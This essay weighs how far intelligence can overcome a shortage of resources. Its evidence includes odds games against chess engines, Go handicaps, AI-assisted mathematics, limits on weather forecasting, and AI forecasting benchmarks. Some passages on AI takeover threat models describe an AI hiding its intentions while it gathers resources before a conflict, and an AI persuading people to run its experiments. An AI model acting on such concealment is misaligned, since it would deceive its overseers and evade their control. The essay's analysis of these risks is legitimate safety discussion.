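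In the video game StarCraft II, both sides act continuously and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players in 2019. Critics of an earlier version had complained that it won partly by controlling its units faster and more precisely than a human could, so DeepMind limited how often the later version could act. In a real conflict, nobody would limit an AI system this way for fairness. Chess results understate the advantage of speed, because an engine that decides in a hundredth of a second must still wait for its opponent to move.

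### How much is a missing queen worth?

All the ratings so far describe contests between sides with equal resources. In chess, a traditional way to make up for unequal skill is "giving odds", which means removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game. This allows a crude test of how much material makes up for how much skill.

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried it against Stockfish at full strength on a popular chess site. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, estimated his own rating at about 1100, well below that of a serious tournament player. His calculated chance of winning an even game was less than one in a million.

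| Pieces removed from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won about 90% |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | First win after about 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

He tried to avoid obvious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, where a queen counts as nine points and a pawn as one, his extra queen gave him 39 points to Stockfish's 30 at the start, a lead of 30%. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, the score becomes 27 to 18, a lead of 50%. Each even exchange increased his percentage lead and left Stockfish with fewer pieces for setting traps.

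The advantage is useful only to someone who can exploit it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth around a thousand rating points to a player near international master level, perhaps 600 to a player rated 1800 and about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. As a child, titotal lost to his father even when his father played without a queen.

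The experiment was a reply to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity's fight against a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a large enough lead in resources to overcome its lead in intelligence. He also concluded, more hopefully, that a weaker AI under human control and with enough resources might defeat a more intelligent one.

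The main objection is that Stockfish plays badly when it is far behind, because it chooses moves assuming the opponent will find the best reply. Without a queen, it loses to best play whatever it does, so it has no reason to prefer a move that would confuse an amateur to one that only delays defeat. Winning from behind requires taking advantage of the opponent's habits, not just guarding against the best reply. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates the difference with rock-paper-scissors, where a player who chooses at random can't be exploited but also gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often.

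### Engines that exploit human mistakes

Leela Chess Zero, a free engine that uses a neural network, now has versions built to play with a handicap. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, its developers began with "contempt", a setting that makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Volunteers then trained separate networks for particular handicaps, and these proved much stronger.

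The chess engine Komodo Dragon played three matches against grandmasters without one of its knights, winning 3 games, drawing 8 and losing 10. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that a network specialised for odds games later won 14, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with the same handicap, in an unofficial match of 15-minute games. It scored 83%, compared with Komodo's 33%, a difference of about 400 Elo points. At the historical rate for chess, gaining 400 points would take about 45 times the compute. The comparison is rough because the opponents and engines differed, but it suggests that knowing how people go wrong can improve results as much as a large increase in compute.

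Later opponents did no better in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Awonder Liang, another grandmaster, won one game, drew seven and lost six when Leela played without a knight. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, played three matches against Leela. According to Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura drew the match in which Leela had no queen and both players had very little time, then lost 14–2 when it had no knight and 9.5–4.5 when it had no rook. He had expected the missing rook to help him more.

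The human players do much better when they have time to think. In November 2025, 19 players in Jerusalem played games with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which corresponds to a rating of 2321. With the same handicap, its rating against top-50 grandmasters had been 2909 in games of about three minutes a side. Leela still played at blitz speed in Jerusalem, with up to 12 games running at once on a home computer, so its rating might have dropped less if it had also had more time to think. Every player who beat Leela in the rook games had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%.

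Another challenge, which had finished by March 2026, offered $300 to the first strong player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive fast games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes more than 400 games that masters and grandmasters played at the slower of the permitted speeds, three minutes each plus a second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose fast-chess rating exceeds 2700, came out ahead. He won 20–14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. The next best player lost 32–25.

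titotal's experiment therefore greatly underestimated what a superior player can do without a queen. In blitz, a person now needs to be close to international master strength, about 2400, to break even against Leela with that handicap. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar error. It assumed that each pawn's worth of material costs 200 points, calculated that AlphaZero without its queen would play at a level of about 1500, and concluded that a 2500-rated grandmaster should beat it reliably. For fast games, that figure is about 900 points too low.

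His broader claim has held up better. Xiong won, and Kaufman estimates that in slow games, an international master rated about 2400 is an even match for Leela when it starts without a rook, and a grandmaster rated about 2600 is an even match when it starts without a knight. If Leela at full strength is rated about 3547, Thompson and colleagues' figure for Stockfish, an extra knight makes up for roughly 950 rating points. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that equals about an 8,000-fold increase. A knight is only 8% of a player's starting material, so in slow chess a small lead in resources can offset a huge lead in computing power, provided that the player with more material is already an expert.

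Go shows a similar pattern. In handicap games, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Shin implies an expected score of about 99.95% without a handicap, yet by one informal estimate, the best professionals need only three or four extra stones to have an equal chance against KataGo, a leading program, on ordinary consumer hardware. KataGo trains partly on games in which one side can search up to eight times as many lines of play as the other. This teaches the stronger side to steer toward positions where a shallow search leads to mistakes, but it is much less specialised than Leela's training. A program trained specifically to exploit professionals could probably give them more stones.

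### What the board leaves out

Real conflicts differ from chess in allowing hidden information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies, and titotal accepts that all of these would favour the more intelligent side. But that side could also face a disadvantage in resources far greater than playing without a queen. An AI caught early might face the world's armies while depending on people for electricity and computers, and titotal remarks that it would be hard to stop a missile strike on its servers by intelligence alone.

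Readers of titotal's post replied that catching the AI early is itself a contest of intelligence. Handicap chess starts with the stronger player short of pieces, but an AI with any choice about when a conflict began could cooperate, gather resources and conceal its intentions until it had a better position. This objection seems right, and it shifts attention from how a conflict would end to whether people could detect preparations for one. The outcome would also depend on what the AI could acquire before the conflict, so safeguards such as monitoring and limits on access could matter most during that period.

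The Effective Altruism Forum post draws a different lesson from AlphaZero and predicts that superintelligence will resemble a more efficient version of human expertise, working under the same physical constraints. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries, experts could understand most of its moves, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. The prediction may well be right for tasks like building power stations, but it offers little reassurance about conflict, because AlphaZero could beat people just by playing familiar moves more accurately.

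*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that a system can dominate without being better at everything. Its example is a "fortress", a position in which one side has more pieces but can't break through. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish calculates that the side with more pieces is winning. These positions are rare, and Stockfish beats everyone despite misjudging them. By analogy, an AI could fail at tasks that people find easy and still win a struggle for control.

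A weakness matters more if opponents can find it and trigger it deliberately. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player, beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games by surrounding one of its groups in a way it didn't recognise as dangerous. Researchers had discovered the trick by training another program to search for flaws. Defenders might find similar flaws in a hostile AI if they could study it beforehand and test their methods safely. Stockfish's record shows only that the flaws people know about in chess engines aren't enough to beat it.

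Yudkowsky's *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* addresses the belief that nobody can be much better than a competent player. Its main character, Mr. Humman, considers himself one of the "top-tier" players in a small town and gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting international master. A young woman points out that this would require a rating of about 2330, which he doesn't have. He loses, but concludes only that the master thinks faster. He can't imagine how the master's moves could be better, since he already knows the same rules and tactics.

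Humman then applies his reasoning to minds in general, saying that language and abstract thought put humans in the top tier of intelligence, beyond which no improvement is possible. The woman replies that a brain limited by the width of a mother's hips and running on twenty watts is unlikely to be the best that physics allows. She also explains why skill can be compared even when styles differ. One player may be better at a particular tactic, but the player with most of the advantages will usually win.

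This is a persuasive argument against assuming that human intelligence is close to the maximum. Chess supports it, since programs passed the best humans and kept improving. But Humman and the master begin with the same number of pieces, so the story gives no reason to expect that a superior mind could overcome an arbitrarily large disadvantage in resources. Xiong's victory over Leela shows that a strong enough player with a large enough head start can beat a far better machine.

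## What does more thinking buy in science and mathematics?

A chess player who is short of pieces can't invent a new one, but in a real conflict the side with fewer resources might make up for the shortage with a new weapon, drug or algorithm. The value of intelligence therefore depends partly on how readily extra thinking leads to discoveries. The longest record of this comes from economists who compare the number of researchers with the progress they make.

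### Rising effort, steady progress

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two quantities:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}$$

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity falls almost everywhere they looked, which means that keeping an industry growing at the same percentage rate takes more and more researchers.

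| Area | Average yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8% |
| Seed yields | about 5% |
| US economy since the 1930s | 5.1% |
| Sample of US firms | about 10% |

A fall of 5% a year halves research productivity about every 14 years. Progress against deaths from cancer and heart disease shows a similar decline. For chips, the decline adds up to the 18-fold fall mentioned earlier, which the industry offset by employing 18 times as many researchers.

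These figures depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define one as a fixed percentage improvement, so going from 2,000 transistors on a chip to 4,000 counts the same as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. They remark that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years would have multiplied density by about 3 million. If density is the output, it grew as roughly the fifth power of the number of researchers, which is a steeply increasing return. That exponent overstates the later researchers' contribution, because they could build on their predecessors' work. Still, counting transistors instead of percentages reverses the conclusion, just as relabelling a test score can.

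Falling research productivity also hasn't prevented steady progress. US research effort grew 23-fold after the 1930s, while the economy's rate of technological progress fell by less than half. At 2% growth a year, output per person doubles every 35 years, so a society can change greatly within a lifetime even though each percentage point of growth takes far more research than it used to. Falling research productivity would matter more if research effort stopped growing. A country can't keep raising the share of its people who do research forever, but AI systems might serve as the extra researchers.

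### AlphaFold and the trend in protein folding

Thompson and colleagues fitted straight lines to performance in several areas of science and engineering, as they had for chess and Go ratings. In weather forecasting, each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. That is a small gain, but the US weather service's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Its typical three-day error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.

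Thompson and colleagues' other scientific example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Researchers score a predicted shape from 0 to 100 by how closely it matches the real one. Thompson and colleagues found that scores rose by 6.7 points with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, raising the score from 60 to 90 would take about 30,000 times the compute.

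The line is based on only five of about 200 papers, because the others didn't give enough information to estimate compute. Two of the five describe DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2, so the trend already includes the breakthrough. For a model with AlphaFold 2's compute, the line predicts a score of about 89, close to the 92 that AlphaFold 2 achieved.

AlphaFold stands out much more clearly when compared with the field's earlier results. For about a decade, the best scores on the hardest proteins in a regular international competition had stayed near 40. AlphaFold raised them to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Computers had also become much faster during that decade, so faster hardware alone doesn't explain the jump.

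A moderate-sized protein has perhaps 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, too many for any computer to search one by one. AlphaFold 2 instead learned from about 170,000 known structures and from the related proteins of many species. When two parts of a chain touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so these paired mutations give clues about the shape. Older methods had no comparable way to use these clues, and extra compute couldn't make up for that.

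A new method can therefore make good use of compute that was nearly useless before. If the method also uses more compute than its predecessors, a line fitted to compute attributes the method's gains to hardware, as in chess. The figure of 6.7 points probably overstates how much the old methods would have improved with more compute, and it is little help in predicting the gains from the next new method.

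### Problems with all-or-nothing answers

Predictions of a protein's shape can improve gradually, but an incomplete proof leaves a mathematical problem open. In 2025, AI's contributions to mathematics were mostly small. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 and matched them on another 36.

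In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's agents then solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million reward. Six months after the unit distance result, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

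A smooth rise in ability can produce a sudden run of results like this. Suppose that the difficulty of 4,000 open problems follows a bell curve and that a system solves every problem below its own level. A system three standard deviations below the average difficulty solves 5 of them. As its level rises in steps of one standard deviation, the total goes to 91, then 635, then 2,000. The steps are equal, but the first adds only 86 solutions, which would be easy to miss, and the third adds 1,365. Once the system passes the average difficulty, equal gains in ability add fewer and fewer solutions. Nobody knows how the difficulty of real open problems is distributed, so we can't use this model to predict where such a run will end.

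*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an internal model and, in October 2026, published results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and proved special cases of another 27%. The results cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as most important. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

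These results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, about three hours of thinking on average. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost $100 to $1,000. If the average leaves out failed attempts, and each failure cost as much as a success, the cost per result would be about 11 times higher, or up to about $11,000, which is still less than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

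Automatic checking helps explain why more compute can improve results so abruptly. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one proof. The checker rejects the failures, so nobody has to read them.

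### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in finite time, at which point the equations break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

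OpenAI's staff began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open prize problems. They asked some groups to prove that fluid flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle an easier question about fluids without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used an AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to other groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the project began.

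The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI hasn't given a price, but the programmer Simon Willison calculated that the whole project's 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, which is several times the prize money and at least 6,000 times the estimated cost of an average October result. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, and the project didn't solve any of the remaining Millennium problems. Even a large amount of thinking can fail to produce a solution if it is below the threshold.

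The people involved chose the problems, noticed which one had become promising and redirected the agents. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the proof used an approach first developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The timing of the breakthrough also depended partly on a decision, prompted by a rumour, to spend money, so the sudden run of results reflects when companies chose to try as well as what their models could do.

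Progress on the Riemann hypothesis was more gradual than the final announcement suggests. The hypothesis concerns certain points where a function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that they lie exactly on its centre line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) reported that Claude had failed to prove this but had raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

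OpenAI's October release then included a proof that no zeros lie in the outer quarter of the strip, an eighth on each side. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin sliver. Specialists have since worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof limits the error in the standard estimate of how many primes lie below *x* to roughly *x* to the power 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower the exponent to 1/2. For primes below 10¹⁶, this would reduce the limit on the error from about 10¹⁴ to about 10⁸.

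These partial results showed progress, but experts and forecasters still did not expect a proof so soon. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. A group of forecasters with strong records gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Smooth capability curves would have helped them little, because nobody knew how much ability the proof required.

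Alpöge played a larger part than OpenAI's staff did. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers the next day. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. If the draft is correct, the AI-assisted proof preceded it by only a short time.

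### A tiny improvement with large consequences

3SUM is the computer science problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and researchers came to treat 2 as a limit. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that lowers the exponent to 1.9992. The same technique lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.9995 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

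The gain in speed is close to zero. For a list of a trillion numbers, the lower exponent saves about 2% of the steps. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even these figures leave out the algorithm's fixed overheads, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous".

The result is important because much other work relied on the old limits. Researchers had shown that a fast method for any of dozens of problems would also give a fast method for 3SUM or shortest routes, and they took this as evidence that all those problems were hard. Many of these conversions led to one task, which is essentially to compute selected entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Computing each entry separately repeats work, while computing the whole product produces many unwanted entries. Claude's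 algorithm shares intermediate results among the wanted entries and skips calculations used only for unwanted ones. Once that task became easier, the existing conversions immediately gave faster methods for 3SUM, shortest routes and many related problems.

The size of the drop hardly matters here, because any exponent below 2 for 3SUM and below 3 for shortest routes is enough to refute the two hypotheses. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (Karingula and Lovett, 2026) refutes them with a simpler argument that AI agents helped find, although its improvement is even smaller. Neither result would be visible on a chart of running times, so a performance curve can look flat despite an important discovery.

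All of these breakthroughs drew heavily on existing human work. The 3SUM algorithm modifies a 1982 method that uses a 1981 identity, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Leech and colleagues describe the October result on the Riemann zeros as a new sieve (a tool for counting primes) that made two existing methods compatible. AI may be finding results that were within reach of anyone who could try enough combinations of existing ideas. If so, returns could fall once the best combinations run out. But each new proof adds material to combine, and four other papers in the October release already cite the one on the zeros.

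These discoveries also gave their discoverers very little power. Leech and colleagues rate the practical value of the result on the zeros as "none", because the computer programs it helps to justify already worked well without it. A proof that idealised fluids can break down doesn't make aircraft fly better. The mathematics of 2026 is strong evidence that a modest rise in ability can suddenly produce results that people had sought for generations. Whether the same can happen with weapons or medicines depends largely on how much of the work of developing them is thinking.

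### Waiting for experiments

Yudkowsky contrasts mathematics, where thought alone can bring progress, with particle physics, where researchers may have to wait for a new accelerator. Amdahl's law gives a way to calculate the cost of waiting. The computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed it for programs running on many processors, but it applies to any project that can only partly go faster. If a share *f* of the project takes as long as before and the rest goes *s* times faster, then

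$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{s}}$$

Suppose a project takes ten months, three of which are laboratory work that nobody can speed up. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take three months, so faster thinking can make it at most 3.3 times as fast.

| Share of the project that can't go faster | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
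|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

This limit is stricter than logarithmic returns. When experiments take up 30% of a project, the first tenfold increase in thinking speed brings most of the possible benefit. But the limit applies to each project separately, and a thousand projects can run side by side if there are enough laboratories.

Yudkowsky replies that smarter researchers would need fewer experiments. In the ten-month example, if better planning eliminated half of the laboratory work, the limit would rise from 3.3 to 6.7. Oil drilling provides data on this effect, because each new well tests a prediction about what lies underground. Thompson and colleagues report that 30–35% of wells succeed without three-dimensional computer models of the rock, and 70% succeed with them. Ten productive wells therefore take about 14 attempts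 with the models, instead of about 30. An average offshore well costs $650 million, so avoiding one dry hole pays for a great deal of computing. But even a perfect model would leave ten wells to drill, and existing models already prevent about four-fifths of the dry holes.

AlphaFold now gives biologists good predictions of many proteins' shapes without months of laboratory work. But AlphaFold 2 was trained on structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years determining. Better thinking reduced the need for new experiments by making better use of old ones, which works only if someone has already collected the right data. In particle physics, for example, two theories may make different predictions only at energies that no accelerator has reached, and no amount of thought about existing measurements can decide between them.

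Drug development can remain slow even when AI speeds up the design work. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein linked to a fatal lung disease and to design rentosertib, a drug that acts on it. The company had a candidate ready for further testing in about 18 months, which is fast for the industry. Safety tests and early human trials then took more than four years. In a 12-week placebo-controlled trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung function improved at the highest dose. The result was encouraging, but the trial was small and larger ones still had to follow. If the design work had taken no time at all, the process up to the 2025 results would have been only about a quarter shorter.

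Regulators require much of that testing to protect patients. A group seeking power might ignore them, but it would still have to find out whether its inventions worked. The AI in Yudkowsky's explosion scenario would wait 72 hours for each order of custom proteins, the turnaround that some laboratories advertise. Five rounds of trial and error would mean 15 days of waiting, but a hundred would mean 300 days however fast the AI thinks, giving its rivals most of a year to notice. The scenario therefore depends heavily on how much the AI can predict before it tests anything, and also on whether it can persuade people to carry out its orders.

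## How far can more thinking predict and persuade?

Weather forecasters have recorded both their errors and their computing power for decades, so their records show how far extra compute extends prediction. Thompson and colleagues estimate that the error in three-day temperature forecasts falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in compute. Errors in four- to seven-day forecasts start larger and fall at nearly the same rate. On these trends, a seven-day forecast needs about a million times as much compute to be as accurate as a three-day one.

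Much of the compute goes into adding detail. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving each box's length, width and height produces eight times as many boxes. The European forecasting centre's boxes were 210 kilometres wide in 1979 and 9 kilometres wide in 2016. Reaching 1 kilometre, with more layers and variables, would take about 2,000 times the compute. Better methods have also improved forecasts, but the US weather service checks that a longer run improves its forecasts before it buys a bigger computer. Thompson says in MIT News' *Q&A* that accuracy "really jumps" when a new machine arrives.

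### Chaos and the two-week limit

Nobody can measure the atmosphere perfectly, and small errors in the starting measurements grow as a forecast runs. Suppose errors double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches size *E*. If the starting error is *e*, the forecast is useful for

$$T = 2\log_2\frac{E}{e}\ \text{days}$$

Halving the starting error extends the forecast by two days. Cutting it to a tenth extends the forecast by 6.6 days, and cutting it to a thousandth by 20. If each halving took eight times the compute, forecasting ten days further would take about 33,000 times the compute.

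A logarithm has no upper limit, so in this example a forecaster with enough resources could predict as far ahead as they liked. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to expect an absolute limit: errors in small features of the atmosphere grow faster than errors in large weather systems. More precise measurements leave errors only in smaller features, where they double sooner. If the first halving of the error adds two days to the forecast, the next adds one day, the next half a day, and so on, all the halvings together can never add more than four days.

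The usual estimate of the limit on useful weather forecasts is about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 study in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, cutting today's starting error to a tenth would add almost 17 days to a forecast. But a 2019 study with a modern model found that such a cut would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days in total, which fits Lorenz's argument that small errors grow faster than large ones. Other simulations put the limit at 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

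Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran it from 732 starting times in 2020, compared each forecast with the actual weather, and worked backwards to find small changes to the starting conditions that would have made the forecast more accurate. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error after ten days. In a smaller set of runs with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days.

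These forecasts relied on hindsight, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the outcome. Some of the changes also corrected for GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to another AI model, the error fell by 21% at most. GraphCast's boxes were about 110 kilometres wide, too coarse to include the small features in Lorenz's argument. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether accurate AI weather models reproduce chaotic growth of errors at all. The experiment weakens the case for a fixed two-week limit on predicting large weather patterns, but nobody knows how to find such starting conditions in time to use them.

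### Superforecasters and AI forecasters

Predictions of human affairs might have a similar limit. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. They think chance causes most of the remaining error and that good human forecasters already perform about as well as possible.

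The best evidence on human forecasting skill comes from tournaments. In 2010 the US government launched one called ACE, in which teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining probability estimates about world events (*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, 2026). The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the winning team. According to *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), his research found that skill varies widely, that training improves it, and that a few "superforecasters" consistently beat their peers. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that even specialists often forecast badly in their own fields.

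Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses such scores to compare AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions cover only events that haven't happened yet, so a model can't have memorised the answers. When *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced the test, the best models did worse than superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Someone who is always 91% confident and right 91%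 of the time would score about 0.08, and the score would be about 0.10 if both figures were 89%.

By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A computer generates half of the test's questions from data such as share prices and records of armed conflict, where looking up past patterns helps a great deal. AI had caught up with superforecasters on those questions in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often need judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters on these.

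But the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the comparison relies on statistical adjustments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that improving machines are being compared with "a frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

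The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. To get the score, it divides the probability the bot team gave to what actually happened by the probability the professionals gave, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A negative score means the bots did worse.

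| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | Probability bots gave to the actual outcome, compared with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

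The newest result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is a practical tie between the professionals and the bots, although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The professionals also had some advantages. In the spring season, they had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while each question was open to bots for only an hour and a half (Metaculus, *FutureEval Spring Results*).

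Bots do even better in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, including first. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

A bot that only matches human forecasters is still valuable if it costs much less. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A government could have a bot forecast thousands of questions a day that nobody would pay a team to consider. Small leads in accuracy can also compound. If a gambler with a bot scored one point more per question than an opponent on the Metaculus scale, and the opponent accepted every bet at odds they thought fair, the gambler could expect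 to multiply their money by about 2.7 over 100 questions. Real opponents would stop betting long before then, or buy the same bot.

### Bad luck or lack of skill?

Even a perfect forecaster would often be wrong about a coin toss. If an event's true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *f*, the average Brier score is

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term measures lack of skill and is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. The second is irreducible uncertainty. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 60% scores 0.22 on average, and one who knows the true chance scores 0.21. About 95% of the first forecaster's average error therefore comes from uncertainty that no amount of thinking could remove.

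Nobody can observe *p* for an election, but scores give indirect evidence. When some people consistently beat others who have the same information, the difference must be skill. Superforecasters did this, which showed that ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit. If extra thinking still improves scores, there is room for more skill. Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard and a longer-reasoning version, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher in all eight cases. Measured against the other bots, GPT-5.1 scored 4.6 in its standard version and 11.3 with more reasoning. Adding more forecasters is no substitute, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

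A limit on forecasting accuracy becomes more plausible when strong forecasters with different methods all stop at the same level. Bots and professionals are now almost equal, and nobody has clearly beaten the market on ForecastBench's market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat the market price they saw with the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

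But forecasters can also reach similar scores because they read the same news and copy the same prices. The true chance in the formula depends on what the forecaster can know. An election is less uncertain to a party with good private polls, and an AI that could read a government's messages might forecast its decisions far better than any superforecaster, without being any more intelligent. The current tie fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it is weak evidence that the limit is near, because the bots went from far behind to level within about a year and have had only two seasons to pull ahead. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been proved false or soon will be. It is too early to say that the forecasting prediction has been proved false.

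### Steering instead of predicting

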